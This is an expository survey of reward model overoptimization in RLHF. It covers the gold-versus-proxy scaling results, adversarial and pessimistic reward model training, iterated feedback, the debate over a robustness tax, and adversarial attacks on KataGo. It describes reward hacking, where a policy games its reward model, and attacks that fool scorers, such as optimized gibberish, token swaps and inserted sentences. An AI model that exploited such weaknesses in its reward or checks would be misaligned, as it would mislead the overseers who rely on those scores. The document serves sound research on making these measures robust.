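A reward model reads text, as a spam filter does, but gives each answer a score instead of a label. To train one, developers collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. If the model gives answers a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), its predicted probability that a person prefers a is

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

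A lead of two points corresponds to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

Developers then optimize a language model, called the policy, against these scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they update the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-n sampling, they leave the policy unchanged, draw n answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Both methods search for high scores, including undeserved ones, so the policy acts as an adversary. It can write any text, so it has no fixed perturbation set. The main limit is how far it may move from its starting point.

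For a reward model, accuracy on held-out comparisons corresponds to standard accuracy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, high held-out accuracy does not guarantee good results once a policy is trained to maximize the model's scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues found that the top-ranked reward model on a standard benchmark gave random gibberish low scores but scored gibberish optimized for high reward above GPT-5's answers.

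### How true reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because asking people to judge answers throughout training is expensive. They treated the gold model's scores as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

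They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R, measured from the original policy's average, follows these curves:

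- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both formulas, a larger β makes the gold score peak earlier. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 samples, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n does for the same gain, so the distance d is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

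Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range that people compared, but a policy can keep adding words far beyond that range. Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for noise, but the true reward would still rise. If the noise and the true reward had equal variances, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of true reward.

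β decreased roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

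Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved one for a simplified model, in which every possible answer has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the policy's average gain in true reward is at most

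σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Data imposes a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of that many Gaussian draws is roughly √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above average, and the learner has no information about any other answer. Some learners come within a constant factor of this bound.

The number of comparisons developers need to benefit from a larger K therefore grows exponentially with K. To double the gain that the data allow, they would have to raise the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

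Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Apart from a constant, the peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), far more slowly than √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The proxies also judged answers to new prompts. The theory does not explain this, because in it a comparison gives no information about answers outside that comparison.

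### Finding adversarial answers without new labels

If ordinary comparisons help this slowly, comparisons aimed at a reward model's weak points might help more. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, generate such comparisons automatically, using disagreement between two reward models as a sign that an answer is bad:

1. Train an attack policy by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Its reward is R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores and λ is about 10. It earns this reward only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt.
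2. Keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer that the target model scores above average, and label the ordinary answer as better.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.

The team ran two rounds, after which the attack no longer worked.

Step 3 assumes that large disagreement means a poor answer instead of asking a human to judge, and the evidence for that assumption is fairly good. In a set-up with a gold model, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 for the attack policy's answers. It was only −0.05 for ordinary answers, so disagreement indicates poor quality only when it is large.

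The group also attacked three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the sampled attacks. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

With real human comparisons, policies optimized against the adversarially trained reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as those optimized against an ordinary reward model. In the gold-model set-up, the highest true reward rose only slightly, so the method mostly delays the decline in true reward.

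This training did not visibly reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The score on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The group also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to keep, so such a small difference means little.

The method needs no new human labels, but it tripled the computation for the full pipeline, including policy training, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Most of the increase went into training the attack policies. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another.

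Bukharin and colleagues tested the new reward models only against further rounds of the same attack. The method also misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly.

### Attacks outside the training set

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did test whether robustness carries over to other attacks. They studied reward models alongside the models that search engines use to find and rank passages, since all of these assign scores to text. They combined four kinds of adversarial training:

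- random edits to characters and words;
- token swaps that use gradients to raise the score;
- a single PGD step on the numerical representation of the tokens;
- inserting an unrelated sentence.

For all but PGD, the training loss includes a penalty whenever the altered text scores higher than the original. The group then attacked the rejected answers to 100 test prompts, with up to 512 rounds of edits each. An attack succeeded if the rejected answer then scored higher than the preferred one. For inserted sentences, an attack succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence raised the preferred answer's score. One further attack, which swaps in words that a language model rates as plausible in context, was not used in any of the training.

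The table gives success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

| Adversarial training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
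| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Some robustness carries over to plausible word swaps. After training on all four kinds, this attack needed 83 edits on average instead of 49, but it still succeeded 97% of the time.

As with image classifiers, a weak test can make a model look far safer than it is. Random edits succeeded against one adversarially trained search model 9% of the time when the attack tried a small number of them, and 78% of the time when it tried more.

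The group also tested whether the combined training reduces reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving better answers. They trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters against reward models of the same size, using two strengths of KL penalty. Policies trained against the more robust reward models tended to have lower per-token KL divergence from the original policy, and stronger adversarial training lowered it further. The paper shows these divergences only as curves.

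A language model then compared answers from the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts. With medium-strength adversarial training of the reward model, the results were as follows:

| KL penalty | Preferred the policy from the robust reward model | Tie | Preferred the policy from the ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |

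The preference is small but statistically significant at both penalties. Stronger adversarial training gave about the same result as medium-strength training. Better answers at a lower divergence are consistent with these reward models being harder to exploit. But the experiment had no gold model, so it does not show how long training could continue before the true reward fell.

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed. Averaged over two benchmarks, it went from 66.9% to 67.8% for the 8-billion-parameter reward model and from 63.3% to 62.9% for the smaller one. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, robust networks usually lose several points of standard accuracy. But these reward models are still far from robust, so we can't infer from them how much full robustness would reduce accuracy.

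The training required no new human comparisons and took about nine hours on four GPUs for the smaller reward model. Tamber and colleagues do not report how long ordinary training takes, so the extra computation is unknown.

They also tested three published reward models from other developers. These models had been trained on 26 million comparisons and, as far as is known, without adversarial training. Random edits succeeded against 86% of answers for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 84% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Inserted sentences worked most often on the largest model.

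These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models resist optimization better, but the two tests differ. A policy under training starts from fluent answers and moves away from them gradually, while these attacks can turn an answer into nonsense. Larger size may help only against the gradual changes that training makes.

Another approach detects exploitation of the reward model instead of removing its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues train one policy to exploit a fixed reward model and a second network to recognize the resulting answers from the reward model's internal activity. They report that a detector trained in one domain helps suppress exploits in others.

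### Collecting new comparisons in each round

Developers can also return to human judges during training. They collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by

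βd log k.

With four rounds, the gain is about 1.4βd. Under the formula, the gain grows without limit as rounds are added, but Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when each round covers too short a distance.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained.

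Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because the fourth proxy then trains on four times as many comparisons as the first. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so comparisons of the kind of answer the policy now writes also help. Running a single round with 4,000 comparisons would show how much of the gain from pooling depends on collecting them in stages.

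Restarting the policy from its original weights in every round gave the best results. Continuing from the previous round's policy did worst, although it is closer to what Gao and colleagues' formula assumes. Once a policy had over-optimized, later reward models could not repair it, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Each round requires new labels and another full run of policy training. With pooling, training the reward model also takes more compute every round. Wolf and colleagues' main results do not include accuracy on ordinary comparisons or tests against deliberate attacks.

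### Pessimistic reward models

The main alternative to adversarial training is pessimism, which means giving low scores to answers when the data provide little evidence about them. Suppose every comparison is between two answers of under 200 words, and the longer answer usually wins. One reward model might keep raising the score as answers grow past 200 words, while another lowers it. Both fit the data equally well, but a policy optimized against the first will write enormously long answers, so a pessimistic learner chooses the second.

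Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, turn this choice into a training objective. Starting from an ordinary reward model r, their method minimizes

[average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers] + β · [prediction loss on the comparisons].

The developer chooses the weight β, which is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves. Each best-of-n answer is the one with the highest score under r itself among n samples. The first term lowers the scores of the answers this search finds, and the second keeps the model consistent with the human choices. This is a min–max problem like the one in adversarial training, except that best-of-n sampling solves the inner maximization directly, with n = 64 in the experiments.

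Xu and colleagues also proved that if the true reward is among the reward models the learner considers, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic model does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the comparisons cover well. The gap shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The guarantee does not apply to good policies whose answers are unlike those in the data, and the method may undervalue such policies.

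They tested the method on summaries of online posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A language model judged how often the policy's summary was better than a human one.

| Reward model | KL penalty in policy training | Preferred to human summary | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

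Without a penalty, optimizing the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, but optimizing the pessimistic one gave good summaries even at a large divergence, so a large divergence is not harmful in itself. The pessimistic model's best result was only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary model's with a penalty, so on this task pessimism mainly replaced the penalty. The gain was larger when the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The pessimistic method scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty and 95.0% for the best other method.

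The pessimistic model needs no new human comparisons. In their main results, Xu and colleagues do not report its accuracy on ordinary comparisons, how much extra computation it needs, or its robustness to attacks other than policy optimization.

An older way to be pessimistic is to train several reward models and lower the score where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the common versions all follow from one formula,

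pessimistic score = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) ),

where the average runs over the models' scores r, and β now sets the degree of caution. If two models give an answer scores of 0 and 2, a very large β gives their mean, 1, and a β near zero gives the lower score, 0. With β = 1 the result is 0.57. Subtracting half the variance from the mean, another common rule, gives 0.5, which approximates the same formula.

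These rules work only if disagreement reveals bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no relation between disagreement and quality for ordinary answers. In their experiments, policy training was more stable with an adversarially trained reward model than with an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism can improve best-of-n sampling, but in a simplified setting that is not meant to be realistic.

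*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a reasoning model close to its starting point while it trains on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when training later continues on the model's own new answers. This constraint applies to the policy, not the reward model, so the result does not contradict Xu and colleagues. But it does mean that methods that prevent over-optimization on a fixed dataset still need testing in later training.

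## Do these costs carry over to learned proxies for human goals?

Some AI safety researchers expect reward models to stay exploitable even as training methods improve. They argue that a learned proxy for human goals is safe to optimize only if it is adversarially robust, and that robustness requires so much data and reduces accuracy so much that developers will probably have to do without it. Much of the evidence about these drawbacks comes from image classifiers, where robustness has a precise definition that does not fit a policy writing free text.

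### The case for a robustness tax

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) compares optimizing a learned reward to attacking a classifier. It calls for adversarially robust reward functions and regular tests for loopholes.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that a proxy with exploitable weaknesses "may not be fully safe to optimize", while a fully robust one should be. They also dropped the assumption that perturbations are small. An optimizer may make unforeseen changes that would be obvious to a person, but there may be no one watching.

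FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, applied this reasoning to most plans for aligning advanced AI in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most plans use a helper model, such as a reward model, to train or check the main system.
2. A moderately resourced adversary can exploit any current learned model that does a non-trivial task.
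3. Robustness costs accuracy, so the most capable models at any time may be especially vulnerable.
4. The main system will therefore exploit its helper, and training will reward the wrong behaviour.

For step 3, the post cites the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as evidence of a "robustness tax". One example is DensePure, a leading certified ImageNet classifier in 2022. Its standard accuracy was 84%, which ordinary networks had reached four years earlier.

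The post rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a reward model, because training then rewards the main system for exploiting that model. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, where the main system only has to match a fixed set of demonstrations. The post gives a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they solve it afterwards and 35% that they never do. Here "solved" means only that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI therefore favoured "fault-tolerant" methods, which would work even if the helper system could be exploited.

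### The reply from fresh feedback

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed in the comments under the post. He argued that if a policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, those answers will appear among the ones that people compare, people will mark them down, and the retrained reward model will stop rewarding them. Until the next batch of comparisons arrives, the reward model therefore only has to be right about the kind of answers the policy is currently writing, not about every possible text.

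On this view, poor robustness is a problem of sample efficiency, because it means developers need human feedback more often. Greenblatt expected larger models to need less feedback. The argument assumes that the people comparing answers are not fooled themselves.

Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the post, accepted much of this but thought the difference in sample efficiency could be enormous, perhaps exponential instead of linear. For example, suppose the correct reward model is one of 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), each of which rates every answer good or bad. One learner uses the majority rating of the remaining candidates. Whenever a policy exploits an error in that rating, the human correction eliminates at least half of those candidates, so there can be at most 20 exploits. Another learner uses a single candidate's rating and discards only that candidate after each correction. It also ends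 up with the correct reward model, but there can be more than a million exploits first.

Gleave saw no reason to expect the corrections in RLHF to generalize better than deliberate adversarial training, which still leaves models vulnerable. He worried most about training for superhuman skills. RLHF may work well now because it mainly brings out abilities a model already has, but teaching new ones would take far more policy training, and people might not be able to supply comparisons fast enough. Greenblatt replied that such failures would appear early, that companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix them, and that a policy that games its reward model is more likely to be useless than dangerous.

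In a later exchange, Gleave agreed that for standard RLHF the problem amounts to sample efficiency. He thought the policy would at worst bounce from one exploit to the next, which he called "probably not that dangerous". He still disagreed about tasks whose answers are too complex for people to judge, because human feedback then cannot correct the reward model. Greenblatt thought his own argument also covered methods in which AI systems help people judge.

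Greenblatt and Gleave also discussed direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Greenblatt thought it should remove the robustness concern for standard RLHF, but Gleave suspected it only makes reward hacking harder to see.

### What a penalty for moving away can do

Both saw a role for the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Gleave acknowledged that the penalty might be enough to make robustness unnecessary.

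The penalty gives only limited protection against the reward model's errors. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of bad answer with probability p, a new policy that writes only those answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from it. With the ordinary reward model and a penalty, the summarization policy of Xu and colleagues ended at a divergence of 9.2, which corresponds to a p of about one in 10,000. A reward model could therefore correctly judge about 99.99% of the starting policy's answers and misjudge every answer from a policy at that divergence.

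The penalty keeps the policy from consistently exploiting flaws that show up only in very rare answers. Fresh comparisons help with the remaining flaws, because once the policy learns to exploit one, a kind of answer that appeared once in 10,000 samples before training becomes common in the next batch.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The evidence for step 3 is weak. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to one constructed distribution, and on CIFAR-10 better training has recovered much of the standard accuracy that early robust networks lost. The DensePure comparison uses networks that differ in design and training, so it can't show whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable or due to the shortcomings of one method.

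Reward models could face a similar trade-off between robustness and accuracy, though. In ordinary answers, length, a confident tone and neat formatting may be weak evidence of quality. A policy can add any of them without improving the answer, much as the adversary in the theorem reverses the weak features. A reward model that does not use these features is harder to exploit but may predict ordinary human choices less well. Nobody knows how large this loss would be. Adversarially trained reward models have so far kept nearly all of their ordinary accuracy, but they are still far from robust.

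Even a real tax might be worth paying. Let r be the proxy and r* the true reward, and consider all the policies that training can reach. Suppose the proxy overrates none of them by more than G on average, and underrates the best one by at most δ. If π is the policy with the highest proxy score and π* is the truly best one, then

r*(π) ≥ r(π) − G ≥ r(π*) − G ≥ r*(π*) − δ − G.

Optimizing the proxy therefore loses at most G + δ compared with the best reachable policy. This bound is 3.1 for a proxy with δ = 0.1 and G = 3, but only 0.9 for one with δ = 0.4 and G = 0.5, even though the first may look better on ordinary answers.

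### From perturbation sets to policies

In this inequality, the set of reachable policies takes the place of the perturbation set. The true reward may vary freely across these policies, whereas theorems about classifiers assume that every input in U(x) has the same correct label. An adversarial image of a cat therefore needs no new label, because it still shows a cat, but someone has to judge each new answer that a policy produces.

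Several of the positive results depend on already knowing the labels of perturbed inputs. The 2026 theorems on bagging allow any perturbation set, but RERM needs the correct label for every point in it. Robust self-training can use unlabelled images because perturbing an image should not change its label. Neither result directly covers a policy whose answers differ in true quality. They could still help with edits that are known not to improve an answer, such as inserting an unrelated sentence.

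The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between image classes have no obvious counterpart for text. Adding "not" can make a correct answer wrong, so good and bad answers can be almost identical in wording. The lower bounds on network size concern fitting noisy or arbitrary labels, and no one appears to have linked them to how much optimization a reward model can withstand.

The lower bounds on data carry over better. If a policy can only reword bad answers in ways that leave them bad, telling its answers from good ones is a robust classification problem in which only one class is under attack. Any method that works for all policies must also work for this one, so some proxies will need far more data to be robust than to be accurate. The bounds do not show whether proxies for human goals are among them. In the closest result for policies, by Aouad and colleagues, the number of comparisons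 needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence allowed.

Another approach takes the worst case over reward functions instead of inputs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against all proxies sufficiently correlated with the true reward and shows that this is equivalent to optimizing with a form of regularization.

A simplified calculation shows why a correlation alone calls for some limit on optimization. Scale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting policy's answers, and let ρ be their correlation. For each answer, let w be how many times more likely the new policy is to write it, and let D be the average of (w − 1)² over the starting policy's answers. If the new policy raises the average proxy score by g, the change in true reward is at least

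ρg − √((1 − ρ²)(D − g²)).

The table applies this to best-of-n sampling with ρ = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores.

| Samples n | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true reward if the proxy's errors are unrelated to its score | Gain in true reward, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.88 | −1.17 |

The worst case rises and then falls, like the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It assumes a contrived true reward that drops among the highest-scoring answers, but a correlation measured on ordinary answers cannot rule out such a reward. The correlation plays a role like that of the radius ε for images, but developers cannot simply choose it and have to estimate it from human judgements.

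### Go programs

Researchers have also tested adversarial robustness in the board game Go, where there is no perturbation set. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to judge positions and searches ahead before each move. Search is measured in "visits", and about 64 per move are enough for superhuman play. FAR.AI's 2023 post describes an adversary, trained with less than 14% of KataGo's training computation, that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The adversary still won 76% when KataGo used 10 million visits.

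*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in Go, because a perfect player in a winning position beats every opponent, ordinary or adversarial. The program's weakness therefore cannot come from an inherent tradeoff between the two. The results of this paper, which Gleave also co-authored, support his conclusion that learned models stay exploitable but remove one of the reasons he gave for it.

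Tseng and colleagues had no radius to set, so they defined robustness in three other ways. A robust program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of computation, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. The second definition would suit reward models well, since it requires no list of permitted changes.

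Tseng and colleagues tested two kinds of adversarial training. In the first, KataGo's developers had begun starting at most a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from positions that exposed the weakness. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, with 18% of its practice games played against that adversary, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. One result in the table, for the December 2023 network, comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's summary of the work.

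| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| After nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | under 5% |

The higher figure for the May 2024 network came from a different adversary, so it does not mean that KataGo had become weaker. Adversarial training made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer did not remove the weakness.

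Both sides of the exchange about feedback can find support in these results. The improved programs quickly learned to beat the adversary they had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. FAR.AI's web page *Adversarial policies in Go* describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy". This fits Greenblatt's picture of a judge that only has to cope with the current policy.

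But new adversaries kept winning, mostly with variations on the same weakness. People find these variations no harder to handle than the original, while the programs had to learn them almost one at a time, like the slow learner in the example with a million candidates. The programs also had better feedback than a reward model gets, since the result of a game is always correct and takes no effort to obtain. However, each adversary trained for a long time against a fixed program. Frequent human feedback is meant to prevent that, so the experiments do not show how a reward model would do if people corrected it every few steps.

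### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier checks a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful material. Anthropic trains such classifiers on synthetic examples, which it generates from a written list of permitted and restricted categories. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company explains that the output classifier assesses an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The research focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms.

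The classifiers wrongly refuse some requests and require extra computation. Anthropic reported that the classifiers it described in early 2025 raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In January 2026, it reported that a new version had a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. The new version screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. This and other changes cut computation to a fortieth of what a single classifier reading every exchange would need.

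These costs are small next to the accuracy that robust image classifiers lose, and they fell quickly. But the classifier's task is easier in some ways than a reward model's. The classifier covers only a few subjects and can refuse uncertain cases, and its developer can update it when someone finds a way around it. A reward model has to rank answers on every subject and score every answer the policy writes during training.

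A reward model could abstain when it is uncertain. Gleave suggested that a helper might answer "I don't know" to suspicious inputs, which he thought would be hard but probably easier than classifying them all correctly. Pessimistic reward models do something similar by giving low scores to unfamiliar answers.

### Larger language models

FAR.AI's post proposed comparing how fast robustness and capability improve with scale. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them will widen. The spam filters in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* showed a favourable trend. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models also became steadily more robust on held-out tests as they trained against a learned attacker.

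Neither result concerns optimizing a policy against a reward model, where the policy may also grow. Gao and colleagues' findings on the sizes of both models were encouraging, but they date from 2022 and cover reward models of at most 3 billion parameters.
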